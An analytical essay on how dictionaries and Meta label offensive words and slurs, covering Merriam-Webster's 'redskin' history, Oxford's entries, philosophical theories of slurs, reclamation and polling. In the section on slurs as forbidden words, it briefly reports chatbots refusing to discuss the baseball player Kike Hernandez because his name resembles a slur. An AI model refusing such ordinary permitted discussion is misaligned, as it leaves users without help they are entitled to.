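Editors qualify a label with words such as "sometimes", "often", "usually" and "chiefly". It is often unclear what frequency these words refer to. Suppose one word offends 30 percent of hearers in every situation, and another offends every hearer in 30 percent of situations. An editor could fairly mark both "sometimes offensive", although a speaker would need quite different advice about each.

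Oxford's editors seem to qualify only one of their two main labels, "derogatory". Pettini (2023), in *The Language of Ethnic Conflict in English Online Lexicography*, studied the Oxford Dictionary of English on the free website Lexico.com. Of 50 ethnic slurs marked only "derogatory", 18 had a qualifier, either "mainly" or "often". None of the 76 marked only "offensive" had one. This may be because Oxford's definition of "offensive" already includes "likely". Nissinen makes a similar point about other dictionaries, whose editors add "usually" to labels even though their definitions of those labels already allow for harmless uses. Almost any slur can occur in a harmless sentence, so an editor could add "usually" to nearly every slur's label, and readers would learn nothing from it.

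The qualifier "now" signals a change over time. In a usage note, Oxford's editors say that "Gypsy" is "now sometimes considered derogatory or offensive", that official writing has largely moved to "Romani" or "Roma", and that "Gypsy" is still the most widely used name among English speakers. Readers can see from the note that the norm is changing and roughly how far the change has gone, which a label alone could not show.

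Editors normally attach a label to a particular sense of a word. According to Defector, Dictionary.com marks the second noun sense of "brave", a Native American warrior, as "sometimes offensive", and gives the same label to "chief" in the sense of a boss.

When a label is too blunt, editors can add a note. Merriam-Webster's longest kind, the usage paragraph, gives the history of a disputed word and of opinions about it, compares those opinions with current evidence, and often adds advice. Editors of dictionaries for foreign learners are more willing to tell readers not to use a word. The key to the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary says this of words labelled "offensive", and Pettini (2023) reports in *Don't Use This Word* that Longman's editors define "taboo" as a label for words people should not use. Nissinen, following earlier work by Juhani Norri, attributes the stronger warnings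 to learners' lack of a native speaker's sense of which words are risky. A learner's dictionary and a general one from the same publisher can therefore treat a word differently while agreeing on the facts.

### Publication

A changed label takes time to reach readers, and some never see it. Oxford sends customers the results of its reviews in regular data updates. Search engines and device makers that license the data then display it in their own way, and a label or explanation can get lost. In The Bookseller, Katherine Connor Martin of Oxford Languages attributes some complaints of sexism to websites that mix thesaurus synonyms into dictionary entries. A printed thesaurus explains at the front what its editors mean by a synonym, but someone reading a search result doesn't see that explanation.

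When Lexico.com, which carried Oxford's dictionary, closed in August 2022, its address began redirecting to Dictionary.com, which uses the Random House text. People who followed an old link to an Oxford label then got an entry by different editors.

### "Redskin", 1890 to 2009

The history of Merriam-Webster's entry for "redskin" is unusually well documented, because the company kept its editors' slips and a writer for Defector read them. The dates below come from that writer's account and from the timeline that Peter Sokolowski, an editor at the company, gave for Mother Jones' *“Often Contemptuous” and “Usually Offensive”* (2013). They cover both the large unabridged dictionary and the smaller Collegiate.

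| Year | Dictionary | Treatment of "redskin" |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | Unabridged | No label; "a common appellation" |
| 1898 | Collegiate, 1st edition | "often contemptuous" |
| 1909 | Unabridged | No label |
| 1910 | Collegiate, 2nd edition | Label removed |
| 1934 | Unabridged, 2nd edition | No label |
| 1961 | Unabridged, 3rd edition | "usually taken to be offensive" |
| 1960s to early 1970s | Abridgements | No label |
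| 1983 | Collegiate, 9th edition | "usually taken to be offensive" |
| 2003 | Collegiate, 11th edition | "usually offensive" |
| 2009 | Learner's Dictionary | "offensive", with a note that readers should avoid the word |

The word may not have begun as an insult. In 2005 Ives Goddard of the Smithsonian Institution traced it to phrases that Native Americans used to distinguish their skin colour from the colonists'. French speakers translated these phrases in the 1760s. The word became derogatory in the nineteenth century, in newspapers and novels that portrayed Indians as savage and settlers as righteous, and by 1898 Merriam-Webster's editors considered it "often contemptuous".

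Nobody knows why the editors removed the label in 1910. Sokolowski declined to guess, but noted that space was always tight in print. The manuscript has not survived, and he said it would probably have shown the words crossed out without a reason. Defector attributes the removal to the white writers whom editors read, who used the word casually. It says they did so because white Americans no longer saw Native Americans as enemies on a frontier, and met them mostly as caricatures in Wild West shows, advertisements, films and sports mascots. This explains well why no Collegiate editor restored the label for 73 years, but less well why it was deleted only 12 years after the first edition, when the editor may simply have been saving space.

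The 1961 label seems to have rested on very little evidence. Defector's writer found no correspondence about it, and suggests that the novelist's remark, on a slip from 1945, may have been enough. The abridgements then left the label out. Their editors drafted from slips that did not mention offence, including half a dozen about a literary critic's division of American writers into "palefaces" and "redskins". Philip Gove, the editor-in-chief, does not appear to have told anyone what to do about the label. The abridgers probably went back to the evidence, found no reason for a label, and had no note from 1961 explaining why their colleagues had added one. They are less likely to have decided that the word had become harmless.

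The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, in an article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *“Redskin” as Slang and Slur*, wrote that the Random House Dictionary of 1967 was the first to label the word offensive, and that no other dictionary did so for more than a decade. This conflicts with Sokolowski's date of 1961 and with a slip in Merriam-Webster's files that records the label "considered offensive" from a rival's 1973 dictionary. Sokolowski is probably more reliable about his own company's books. But publishers alter large dictionaries between printings, so the label may have entered the third edition after 1961, in which case some of the abridgers had no label to drop.

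The date when dictionaries began labelling the Washington football team's name as offensive mattered in court. Native American petitioners had challenged the team's trademark, and the case depended on whether the name was already disparaging when the trademark was registered in 1967. The team's lawyers argued that dictionaries had added the label only because a few activists pressured them. Nunberg, in *When Slang Becomes a Slur*, replied that lexicographers are "creatures of their age". The 1961 dictionary warned readers about the main slurs for Black, Chinese and Jewish people, but not about several equally plain insults for gay men, Mexicans and others. The lack of a label before 1967 therefore did not settle whether the name was disparaging at the time.

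By the 1970s Native Americans were objecting in public. Students at Dartmouth College had demanded in 1968 that the college drop its mascot, and in 1972 Native leaders complained to the Washington team, whose president called the matter "silly". In March 1977 two Merriam-Webster editors, Mairé Weir Kay and Dan Hopkins, followed up the slip about the rival's label by discussing "redskin" for a new edition of the company's school dictionary. Kay thought the word sounded offensive and asked whether they could leave it out, as they would other smear words. Hopkins saw a "significant difference in intent" between the slurs Kay had mentioned and the words "redskin" and "paleface", but he agreed that the dictionary could do without these two if it dropped both.

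In a letter that arrived that December, Joyce C. Brunette of Washington, D.C., wrote that others used the word for her people, who did not use it for themselves. She asked the company to say in its next edition that the meaning was "abusive and insulting". When Kay resumed the discussion in 1978, another editor, E. Ward Gilman, called the word "hardly a term of praise or even neutrality". Kay replied that nobody needed the term, and that she would drop it "if it can be felt as offensive". She was now considering how hearers might feel, whereas Hopkins had considered what speakers intended. In 1980 Bert Samqua, an editor at the newspaper of the Seminole Tribe of Florida, wrote that the definition was demeaning and also untrue, since no Indian is red in any sense the dictionary gave for "red". If the company had to keep the word, he wrote, it should call it slang and "usually taken to be offensive".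 A stamp on his letter shows that the editors used the letter for the 1983 Collegiate, where that exact phrase appeared.

In 2003 the editors cut "taken to be", so they were now describing the word itself as offensive rather than reporting other people's opinion of it. They kept "usually", however, and Daniel Snyder, who then owned the team, could point out that "usually" is not "always". A note in Merriam-Webster's 2009 learner's dictionary described the word as "very offensive", without "usually", while the company's free online dictionary still had "usually offensive", so the strength of the label depended on which dictionary a reader used. The team gave up the name in 2020, after companies such as FedEx and Walmart threatened to withdraw their sponsorship.

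### Words for women

Editors can also change how an entry treats people without touching its labels. In 2019 Maria Beatrice Giovanardi, a public relations consultant, started a petition against the insulting synonyms and sexist example sentences in Oxford's entries for "woman". Almost 34,000 people signed it. Martin replied that the material came from the Oxford Dictionary of English and the Oxford Thesaurus of English, which describe current usage from corpus evidence, and that none of it was in the OED. She said the editors did mark offensive terms, for example by labelling "bit" as "derogatory" when it means a woman. They could not make the entries for "man" and "woman" fully parallel, because people use the words differently. Corpora have plenty of examples of "man about town" and very few of "woman about town".

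Even so, Martin promised a review, and in November 2020 Oxford published revised entries. According to Giovanardi, the editors removed many derogatory synonyms, such as "baggage" and "piece", and many sexist phrases, and changed the wording so that a wife no longer had to be a man's wife. She said Oxford had "quite revolutionised" the definition.

The change did not refute Martin's defence, because the editors could accept the criticism and still claim to describe usage. Corpus evidence can show that people call women "baggage", but it can't settle whether to list the word under "woman", where someone looking for an ordinary synonym will find it.

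They kept "bitch". At a panel discussion in March 2021, Martin said that leaving out part of a word's use would be "akin to censorship", and that the word can also be neutral or friendly, as when women greet one another with it. Eleanor Maier, an OED editor, said that they had traced a neutral use back to 1785 and were revising the entry. In Oxford University Press' *Excluding offensive or derogatory terms in the dictionary* (2021), Maier adds that editors must also give context and state when a term is derogatory or highly offensive. Giovanardi accepts a full record in the historical dictionary but wants everyday dictionaries to be more "person-centric", and she has continued to campaign about the word. A single label for "bitch" would be wrong for either the insult or the greeting, so the dispute is mostly about what readers see first.

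### "Terf"

In June 2022 the OED added "Terf", an acronym for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist", which it dates to a 2008 blog. Many of the people the word describes consider it a slur, while others use it as a plain description of a political position. The editors decided against a "derogatory" label because not everyone considers the word derogatory. Instead, they added a note in smaller type that it is "typically regarded as derogatory" and that its coiner meant it neutrally. Fiona McPherson, a lexicographer at the OED, told the New Statesman that the editors had weighed the coiner's intentions and the fact that "it's not always just a straight-out insult". They found a note more accurate than a label of "derogatory" or "chiefly derogatory".

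The coiner's intentions are a weak reason. Doctors who introduced "moron" as a clinical term presumably meant no insult either, and that has no bearing on whether the word insults people now. McPherson's point that present use varies is better, although "chiefly" exists for such cases. In effect, the editors gave readers more information in a less visible place. Readers of the whole entry learn that most people take the word as an insult and that this was not its original purpose, but they will miss both facts if they only glance at the definition or see it on a website without the note.

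### "Yid"

The OED's second edition, of 1989, defined "yid" as a "usu. offensive" name for a Jew. Language Log's *Yid* describes how the editors split the entry into two senses in January 2020. The first, a Jewish person, now has the label "In non-Jewish usage offensive and chiefly derogatory". The second is a supporter of or player for Tottenham Hotspur, a London football club that has a traditional Jewish following and whose fans chant the word. The editors call this sense "originally and frequently derogatory and offensive, though also often as a self-designation".

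The new wording for the first sense is more useful than the old because readers learn from it that Jewish speakers may use the word inoffensively. The old label's "usually" implied that there were exceptions but didn't specify when they occur.

Most of the objections concerned the football sense. Tottenham called the definition "misleading" because it did not distinguish contexts. The club said that it had never accommodated the word in its shops or on its channels, and that its fans, Jewish or not, had never used it to cause offence (The Independent's *Dictionary definition of ‘Yid’ now includes Tottenham fans*). Jewish groups had a different complaint. According to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *CAA to write to Oxford English Dictionary calling for edit* (2020), the definition of the related word "yiddo" left out its use as abuse by rival fans, which might hamper efforts to control it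 in football. One organisation quoted in Jewish News' *Spurs criticises ‘misleading’ new dictionary definition of ‘yiddo’* called the chanting a "badge of shame" for the club. Supporters were also divided. In a club survey, almost half of the 23,000 who voted wanted less of the chant or none.

Oxford University Press replied that it labelled "yiddo" "offensive and derogatory" and that the reference to Tottenham reflected the evidence. Associated Press (2020) reported that the dictionary included the further context amid these concerns. It's unclear whether the editors added the labels in response to complaints, or whether the entries already had them and only the public list of new words left them out. The second explanation is plausible because Campaign Against Antisemitism was quoting from that list. If so, the editors had labelled the words properly but caused the offence by publishing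 the definitions without the labels.

The linguist Lynne Murphy defended the entry in the Guardian, in an article quoted in Bookninja's *Stop using dictionaries to support your pedantry* (2020). She made the usual argument that dictionaries record usage, and added that the OED in particular is a tool for historical study. Oxford had put the football sense only in the OED, not in its dictionaries of current English. Her argument is a fair defence of including the sense, but Campaign Against Antisemitism agreed that a dictionary should reflect usage and wanted the entry to include the abusive usage too.

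### How consistent the labels are

Because editors make decisions in these ways, dictionaries are likely to disagree. In Wachal's comparison of 25 dictionaries, no slur had a wider range of labels than "redskin". But the dictionaries went back to the eighteenth century, so much of that range comes from change over time, not disagreement between editors.

Nissinen's dictionaries were closer in date. Nissinen looked up 37 potentially insulting words for the British, Americans, Irish, French, Germans and Mexicans, and found 382 entries, of which 285, or 75 percent, contained a warning. British learner's dictionaries had warnings in 57 of 58 entries, general dictionaries in about three-quarters, and two slang dictionaries in fewer than half. About 36 percent of the warnings were labels alone, 20 percent were part of the definition, 15 percent were usage notes, and the rest combined these methods.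 Software that read only the labels would have missed more than a third of the warnings.

The thesis also makes it possible to compare the publishers discussed here.

| Dictionary | How it defines its labels | Entries with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster's Collegiate | One shared definition for four labels | 10 of 15 |
| Oxford Dictionary of English | Separate definitions | 21 of 24 |
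| OED | None | 24 of 35 |
| Random House Unabridged (Dictionary.com's main source) | Separate definitions | 16 of 22 |

The differences between 10 of 15, 24 of 35 and 16 of 22 mean very little, because the counts are small and each dictionary left out some of the words. In 2020, the OED said that it always labels sensitive and derogatory words as such, according to The Forward's *Oxford English Dictionary adds ‘yiddo’ and definition of ‘yid’*. This conflicts with the count from five years earlier, when 11 of the OED's 35 entries had no warning. Some of those words may not have deserved one, and the editors have revised some entries since.

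The 75 percent figure doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody has established which of the 37 words should have a warning. The rate also depends on the words chosen. Nissinen found warnings in 57 percent of the entries in Webster's Third, but Norri, using a different list of nationality words, had found them in 85 percent.

Warnings also varied by the group insulted. Editors put warnings on 92 percent of entries for words for Mexicans but only 51 percent of those for Americans. The three American college dictionaries warned about every word for Mexicans they listed but no word for Americans. That may be sound judgement, as insults tend to hurt more when they target a group with a history of mistreatment. But editors may also find it harder to imagine their own nationality being insulted. Nissinen's check of three words in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British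 texts, gives the second explanation some support, though the sample was small. "Yank" had a warning in only half of the dictionaries, yet quite a few of the corpus examples were hostile. "Boche", an old word for Germans, had one in almost every dictionary, though several examples were neutral.

An earlier study found a similar pattern for race. According to Pettini's summary, Henderson (2003) compared slurs for Black and white Americans in five dictionaries. The online OED had the most slurs but did not label them consistently. The editors of Merriam-Webster's online Collegiate tended to label words for Black people "offensive" and words for white people "disparaging". Merriam-Webster defines both labels the same way, so readers could not have known what the difference meant.

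Pettini's own study is the most detailed for a single dictionary. Pettini started with 285 English terms from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs and looked them up on Lexico.com in August 2022.

- 227 of the 285 were in the dictionary.
- 179 of those 227 had a sense that referred to an ethnic group or nationality.
- 146 of those 179, or 82 percent, had some indication that the word was offensive or derogatory.

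About half of the original list therefore had a warning. The missing warnings matter less than that share suggests, because Wikipedia's list includes words such as "pancake" and "teapot", which are used as slurs only rarely or in certain places. Of the 33 relevant entries without a warning, some, such as "rosbif", a humorous French name for the English, hardly need one. Others are less clear, such as "Indon", an Australian word for an Indonesian, which the editors labelled only "informal". Pettini also notes that "shylock" was labelled "offensive", but only as a word for a moneylender who charges extortionate interest, with no mention that many people hear it as an insult to Jews. A program that checked only whether the word had a label would have counted that entry as correct.

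Nissinen suggests that dictionaries might do better with a single marker for both "offensive" and "disparaging", because editors struggle to tell them apart and most readers only want to know whether to be careful. Merriam-Webster's shared definition already comes close to this. A single marker would make the labels more consistent, but it would lose the distinction that the label for a word like "Eskimo" depends on.

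## Whose reaction makes a word offensive

An editor who labels "Eskimo" "sometimes offensive" has given weight to how the people it names react, even though many speakers mean no harm by it. Another editor could give more weight to what speakers intend or to what most people think. Philosophers of language debate a closely related question, what makes a word a slur. Their answers differ on who can change a word's status and what evidence would show that it has changed.

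### The insult as part of the meaning

Christopher Hom's 2008 theory holds that a slur means something insulting, which is close to what most people would say if asked. On his account, a slur for Chinese people means roughly that they ought to suffer certain kinds of discrimination, for having certain bad qualities, because they are Chinese. Racist institutions fix this meaning, much as doctors fix the meaning of "arthritis" even for a patient who misuses the word, so someone who uses the slur fondly still insults people with it. Hom also concludes that the slur is true of nobody, since nobody deserves such treatment for their ancestry.

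If Hom is right, a slur should weaken as the discrimination behind it weakens, and a campaign about the word alone should achieve little. American slurs for the Irish fit this prediction well. Names for Black Americans fit it less well, because "Negro" became unacceptable while legal discrimination was being dismantled, though Hom could reply that "Negro" was never a slur of this kind.

The theory has trouble with denials. If the insult were part of what a sentence claims, denying the sentence should remove it, but "there are no such people in my class" is still offensive when a slur replaces "such people". Hom and his co-author Robert May reply that speakers who use a term, even in a denial, imply that it applies to somebody. Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, repeats a good answer to this. A parent who tells a child that there are no monsters in the closet does not imply that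 monsters exist. He adds that, strangely, the theory would mean that a concentration camp commandant who swore, using a slur, that he had never killed any Jews could not be accused of perjury.

Another objection is the "specificity problem". Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, describes it as the charge that any insulting meaning is too specific to cover everything people do with a slur. Hom (2025) maintains that a meaning-based view can answer all these objections.

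### The word as forbidden

Anderson and Lepore (2011) argue in *Slurring Words* that a slur offends because people have forbidden it, not because of what it means, and that it offends those who care about the ban. Their best evidence is that slurs can offend even inside quotation marks, where a word's meaning normally doesn't have its usual effect. For example, a sentence explaining what "but" means doesn't draw a contrast. Yet newsreaders say "the N-word" even when they would clearly be quoting someone else. In 1999 a Washington official resigned after people took offense when he described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that only resembles a slur. The chatbots that refused to discuss Kike Hernandez made a similar mistake.

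The people who impose the ban on a word are mostly those it targets. Anderson and Lepore write that a word becomes a slur once "relevant individuals" declare it one, though they admit that it is hard to say who is relevant. Others also have to accept the declaration. Jesse Jackson's attempt to retire "black" in 1988 failed, they say, because many Black Americans had good associations with the word, such as "Black Power".

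Under this theory, organised objections are an editor's main evidence that a word has become offensive, and the change happens roughly when people accept those objections. The theory would also partly support the argument of the Washington football team's lawyers, because "redskin" would not have been a slur in 1967 if few people had yet objected to it. But the activists whom the lawyers dismissed would have been the people entitled to make it one.

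Nunberg cites that dating as a reason to reject the theory. He argues that people forbid words because the words already insult them, and that only a handful of slurs are so taboo that their sound alone causes alarm. A ban also doesn't distinguish slurs from swearwords.

Lepore has since changed his view. In *Inflammatory Language*, a 2025 book with Una Stojnić, he argues that words offend because of associations set off by their sound or spelling, according to the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2025), which published a set of replies. In one reply, *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) argues that the sound offends only because hearers recognise it as a particular word. Code words are also difficult for the new view to explain, since racists have used "Monday" in place of a slur for Black people and the sound of "Monday" offends nobody.

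### The word as a badge

Nunberg reverses the usual explanation, arguing that "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". In his view, "redskin" means exactly what "American Indian" means, and the insult comes from the speaker's choice to use a word that belongs to people known for their contempt instead of the expected one. He compares this with a university dean who says that a lecturer who neglects research "ain't gonna get tenure". "Ain't" means the same as "isn't", but by borrowing the speech of people without degrees, the dean implies that the point is obvious to anyone.

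Nunberg illustrates how a word becomes derogatory with "Sassenach", the Gaelic name for the English. Gaelic speakers mostly disliked the English, but they had no other name for them and could have used this one in a compliment. It became derogatory when Scots and Irish people who spoke English chose it over "Englishman".

This theory best fits how dictionaries are written, since editors define "redskin" as an American Indian and mark the contempt in a separate usage label. Nunberg regards such labels, like "archaic", as information about a word and its users.

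It also predicts that a word can become offensive even if the people who say it have not changed, because everyone else has adopted a new default term. "Homosexual" appeared in 9 articles in a large newspaper archive in the 1920s and 18,139 in the 1980s, as it replaced slang and euphemism in educated use. By the late 1970s "gay" was replacing it, and a speaker who now refers to "homosexuals in the military" sounds committed to older attitudes. An editor can track this kind of change in a corpus by checking which publications have switched.

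Nunberg's theory has more trouble with speakers who mean well. When he wrote, polls suggested that most Americans thought the football team's name was respectful. He replies that they were borrowing the word from old Westerns, where it expressed a condescending and racist view of Native Americans. The columnist Pat Buchanan watched the same films and saw people who "stood, fought and died and did not whimper". To decide which reading of the films is right, Nunberg, who was an expert witness for the Native American petitioners against the team, relies partly on how Native Americans hear the word. His account therefore depends on hearers' reactions as well as facts about speakers.

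Matthew Stone, another contributor to the Croatian symposium, explains offensiveness through a combination of prohibitions, associations with the word and connections between concepts. Some mixture like this is probably right, since an almost unsayable slur and a merely dated word like "Oriental" don't seem to offend in the same way.

### "Queer" and who may say it

Outsiders used "queer" as an insult for gay people for much of the twentieth century. Around 1990, activists, notably the New York group Queer Nation, began defiantly calling themselves queer, and the word now appears in the names of university courses.

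Nunberg divides reclamation into stages. At first a reclaimed slur keeps its full force, and the joke or defiance depends on everyone knowing that. Later the reclaimed use becomes a convention of its own, and people who say the word are no longer mocking those who used it in hatred. He counts a word as having two established uses only when outsiders can say it without the old insult, a stage most slurs never reach. "Queer" has reached it in phrases such as "Queer Studies", and has also widened to cover a range of gender identities. If the harmless use becomes normal everywhere, the hostile one may die out, as it did for "Tory" and "Whig".

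Jusińska (2021) explains Jeshion's distinction between two ways reclamation can start. In "pride" reclamation, members of the group deliberately adopt a slur as a public label in order to change attitudes. In "insular" reclamation, they use it among themselves, at first without any such aim. "Queer" is a clear case of pride reclamation. Insular reclamation is harder to document because it may leave almost nothing in print, whereas public reclamation leaves slogans and manifestos that an editor can cite.

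Philosophers disagree about why insiders may say a word that outsiders may not. Dictionaries often list the friendly use as a separate sense. Anderson and Lepore object that if the word had a second, harmless meaning, outsiders could choose that meaning too, and they can't. For example, a white teacher in Kentucky was suspended for addressing Black students with a variant of the best-known slur against them, in a misjudged attempt at friendliness. Anderson and Lepore propose instead that the ban on the word has an escape clause, like the exemption for medical supplies in trade sanctions. Members of the group may use it in the right circumstances, and as the friendly use spreads, some outsiders may too.

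Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, present cases in which people outside the group successfully reclaim a slur under special circumstances. They conclude that the rule that only insiders can reclaim a slur is an approximation. That seems right for "queer". A straight lecturer who teaches queer theory does not insult anyone by using the term, but would if he called a student "a queer".

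*The successes of reclamation* (2023), by the same two philosophers, separates two kinds of success. A use is "felicitous" if it counts as a move in reclaiming the word, and it has "accomplishment" if it achieves the goals of reclamation, such as pride, solidarity or weaker discrimination. For an editor, enough felicitous uses justify recording a reclaimed sense, but they don't justify removing the label from the hostile one. As Antony notes, a reclaimed word still offends when someone uses it as a slur.

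Some experimental evidence suggests that reclaiming a derogatory term can work. The psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments in which people applied derogatory terms, including "queer", to themselves. Observers judged the speakers and their group more powerful and rated the terms less negatively. The experiments measured immediate judgements, whereas reclamation in society takes decades. Reclamation can also backfire, because hearers who miss the irony take the word as the ordinary insult and may conclude that the insult is acceptable.

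Members of the group disagree about this. Anderson and Lepore mention a vocal group of Black Americans who oppose even friendly use of the best-known slur, because they think it helps spread racist ideas among outsiders. The American gay-rights organisation GLAAD has warned journalists that not everyone in the community accepts "queer". Some older people heard it mainly from those who attacked them, while a younger activist may be proud of the word. On Nunberg's account both can be right, because they belong to groups with different conventions. An editor can record both conventions, as the OED did for "yid" by limiting one label to non-Jewish usage.

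### Majorities, minorities and the team name

If majority opinion decided how a word is labeled, the people a slur names would nearly always be outvoted, because they are usually a small share of the population and the only ones it insults. Most Americans saw no harm in "Redskins", but they were reporting that a word for somebody else didn't bother them. Their opinion is therefore evidence about whether the word is "derogatory", but only weak evidence about whether it is "offensive".

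The case for asking the group a word names rests on the principle that every group should decide what others call it, and especially what they don't. Nunberg traces this principle to the 1950s and 1960s, when "slur" acquired its present sense. In the newspapers and magazines he searched, "racial slur" occurs 17 times before 1960 and 2,015 times in the 1980s. The principle is widely accepted now, but it assumes that the group has a single view.

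American trademark law once set the threshold below a majority. In June 2014 the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board cancelled the football team's registrations, under a rule against disparaging marks, because the word offended a "substantial composite" of Native Americans. The board estimated that share at about 30 percent or more, based largely on the size of the National Congress of American Indians, which opposed the name. A dissenting judge thought the evidence too thin. The number of people an organisation represents is a poor substitute for asking those people whether a word offends them.

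Pollsters who did ask got very different answers.

| Survey | Native Americans asked | Method | Offensive | Not bothered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Annenberg Election Survey, 2004 | 768 | Telephone, choice of two answers | 9% | 90% |
| Washington Post, 2016 | 504 | Telephone, same question | 9% | 90% |
| Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 | 1,021 | Online, scale of agreement | 49% | 38% |

Sampling error can't explain the gap. With simple random samples, the Post's 9 percent would be compatible with a true figure of roughly 7 to 12 percent, and the 49 percent with a true figure of roughly 46 to 52 percent. The telephone surveys asked whether people found the name offensive "or doesn't it bother you", which makes mild dislike hard to express, and some people may be reluctant to complain to a stranger on the phone. The psychologist Stephanie Fryberg and her colleagues let people answer in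 private and choose a degree of agreement, but recruited them online rather than by random sampling. All three surveys relied on people to identify themselves as Native American.

In Fryberg's study, opposition was higher, at about two-thirds, among people who often took part in tribal cultural practices. Their view should arguably count for more, because the name affects a larger part of their lives. But if editors gave extra weight to the most committed members of every group, they would tend to find offence everywhere.

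Under the board's 30 percent threshold, the name would have been acceptable according to the telephone polls and offensive according to the online study. How the question is asked therefore matters more here than whether the threshold is a third or a half. None of the surveys is good enough to settle the matter alone, but the two telephone polls make it unlikely that nearly all Native Americans objected, and the online study makes it unlikely that the objectors were only a handful of activists.

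A low threshold protects the minority of a group who find a word insulting, but it can also prevent another minority of the same group from reclaiming the word. The trademark office refused to register the name of the Slants, an Asian American rock band whose members had chosen it to reclaim the slur, because other Asian Americans might find it disparaging. In 2017 the Supreme Court sided with the band and struck down the rule against disparaging trademarks as a restriction on free speech, which also ended the case against the football team.

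Dictionary editors can avoid a single threshold by writing "sometimes offensive" when a substantial minority of the group named objects and "offensive" when most do, with the share and the survey date in a note. Polls measure only whether people take offence. *The Pragmatics of Slurs* separates actual offence from rational and warranted offence. People can fail to take offence when it is warranted, or take offence when it isn't, as some did at the official's word for "stingy".

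### A constant duty and changing conventions

The last distinction suggests that more matters than people's reactions. Sarah Buss argues in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) that manners matter morally because people use them to acknowledge one another directly as worthy of respect. Cheshire Calhoun argues in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) that civility consists in showing respect, which requires signs that others will recognise. On both accounts, the duty not to demean people can stay the same while the signs of respect change.

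This explains why a polite American could write "Negro" in 1955 and "Black" in 1975 without any change of moral view. It also explains how people treat honest mistakes. Nunberg imagines a foreigner who says "Orientals" and gets a friendly correction, because he thought it was the normal word. *Contested Slurs* describes a speaker who knows that others object to the same word but keeps using it because she means nothing rude by it. Unlike the foreigner, she can't plead ignorance. She might say that the convention is silly, and some conventions are, but she can't reasonably expect others to hear respect in a word that she knows they take as disrespectful.

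The duty also covers more than slurs. Nunberg found no widely used American slur for Muslims, despite strong hostility towards them after 2001. Crowds expressed that hostility by chanting ordinary words, which no list of offensive terms would catch.

One objection is that conventions of respect can be unjust. In Alabama in 1963, court officials addressed white witnesses as "Mr" or "Miss" and Black witnesses by their first names. Mary Hamilton, a civil rights worker, refused to answer a prosecutor who called her "Mary", and the judge jailed her for contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the contempt ruling the next year. An observer who faithfully recorded courtroom usage would have called the prosecutor's manner normal and Hamilton's rude. Calhoun's account has particular difficulty here because the shared signs of respect may themselves need changing.

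Part of the objection is that the observer would have described the language badly, by recording only how the people who ran the court used it. Black Alabamians knew what it meant for a lawyer to withhold "Miss", and asking them would have revealed the insult. Dictionary editors who relied on white writers for evidence about "redskin" made the same mistake.

Better evidence of how people react to a word doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may not feel safe enough to object or may have learned to expect nothing better. Nunberg notes that older speakers used "cripple" with sincere compassion, and that others now hear suppressed revulsion in it and believe it was always there. A survey of disabled people a century ago might have found that few were offended by the word, but it's not obvious that this would have made it respectful. Someone has to be able to criticise a convention before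 most people reject it, as activists did with "Negro" and Jackson tried to do with "black".

An editor can't tell which criticism will prevail, and would misreport usage by labelling a word offensive in the hope that people will come to see it that way. Those who think a convention is unjust can say so in a note that tells readers what to avoid and why, so that the label can still be based on how people react.

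## How online platforms keep lists of slurs

A dictionary editor who is unsure whether a word offends people can write "sometimes" or add a note, but a social media company that bans a word has to decide whether each post containing it stays up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps confidential lists of slurs for different languages and regions. These lists are the closest existing practice to enforced dictionary labels. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created in 2020 to review its disputed moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations.

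### How a word gets on and off a list

Each of Meta's slur lists covers a "market", a combination of countries and languages or dialects. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, regional staff study how people in the market use a word, what they mean by it and how common it is on the platforms. Moderators and outside organisations can also propose words, and Meta searches for new variants of slurs. The regional staff must collect and assess at least 50 posts containing the word, along with news articles or academic work that explains its background. Policy staff then check the evidence against Meta's definition of a slur. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* adds that public policy and communications staff also consider government regulation and local culture, a step with no obvious equivalent in dictionary editing.

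Fifty posts are too few to show that harmless uses are rare, though they are a reasonable start. If staff drew 50 posts at random and all were hostile, the harmless share could still be as high as about 7 percent, by the Wilson calculation used earlier. For a word that appears in a million posts a year, that could mean 70,000 harmless posts. Meta also doesn't explain how staff choose the 50. If they begin with posts that users have reported, the sample will overrepresent hostile uses.

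Meta's 2022 definition of a slur required that a word be "inherently offensive" and that people use it to insult others over a trait such as race or religion. By 2025 the definition covered words that inherently create "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", often because of their ties to past discrimination and violence. The newer definition puts more weight on a word's effect on the people it refers to.

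Meta still lets users write a listed word if they are referring to themselves, discussing, reporting or condemning the slur, using it in an explicitly positive way, or using another of its meanings. It expects them to make their intention clear. If the context is missing and no exception plainly applies, moderators lean towards removal, so someone who quotes a slur without comment risks losing the post.

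Once a year, Meta's operations and regional staff review its slur lists to decide whether each word is still as offensive as when they listed it. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024) describes extra audits around elections and during crises. Staff can also propose removing a word at any time. Meta has published no numerical threshold for adding or removing a word.

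### South Africa and the Arabic lists

In May 2021 a Facebook user in South Africa wrote that poverty and landlessness among Black people had grown since 1994, and mocked Black people who thought sharing schools and neighbourhoods with whites had raised their status. The post called them several names, including two slurs, one of which is the country's most severe racial insult. Meta removed the post because both words were on its slur list for Sub-Saharan Africa. The Oversight Board agreed with the removal in its *South Africa slurs* decision. South African civil society groups had told Meta in 2019 that people used the more severe word to demean Black people, and Meta said Black South Africans had never reclaimed it.

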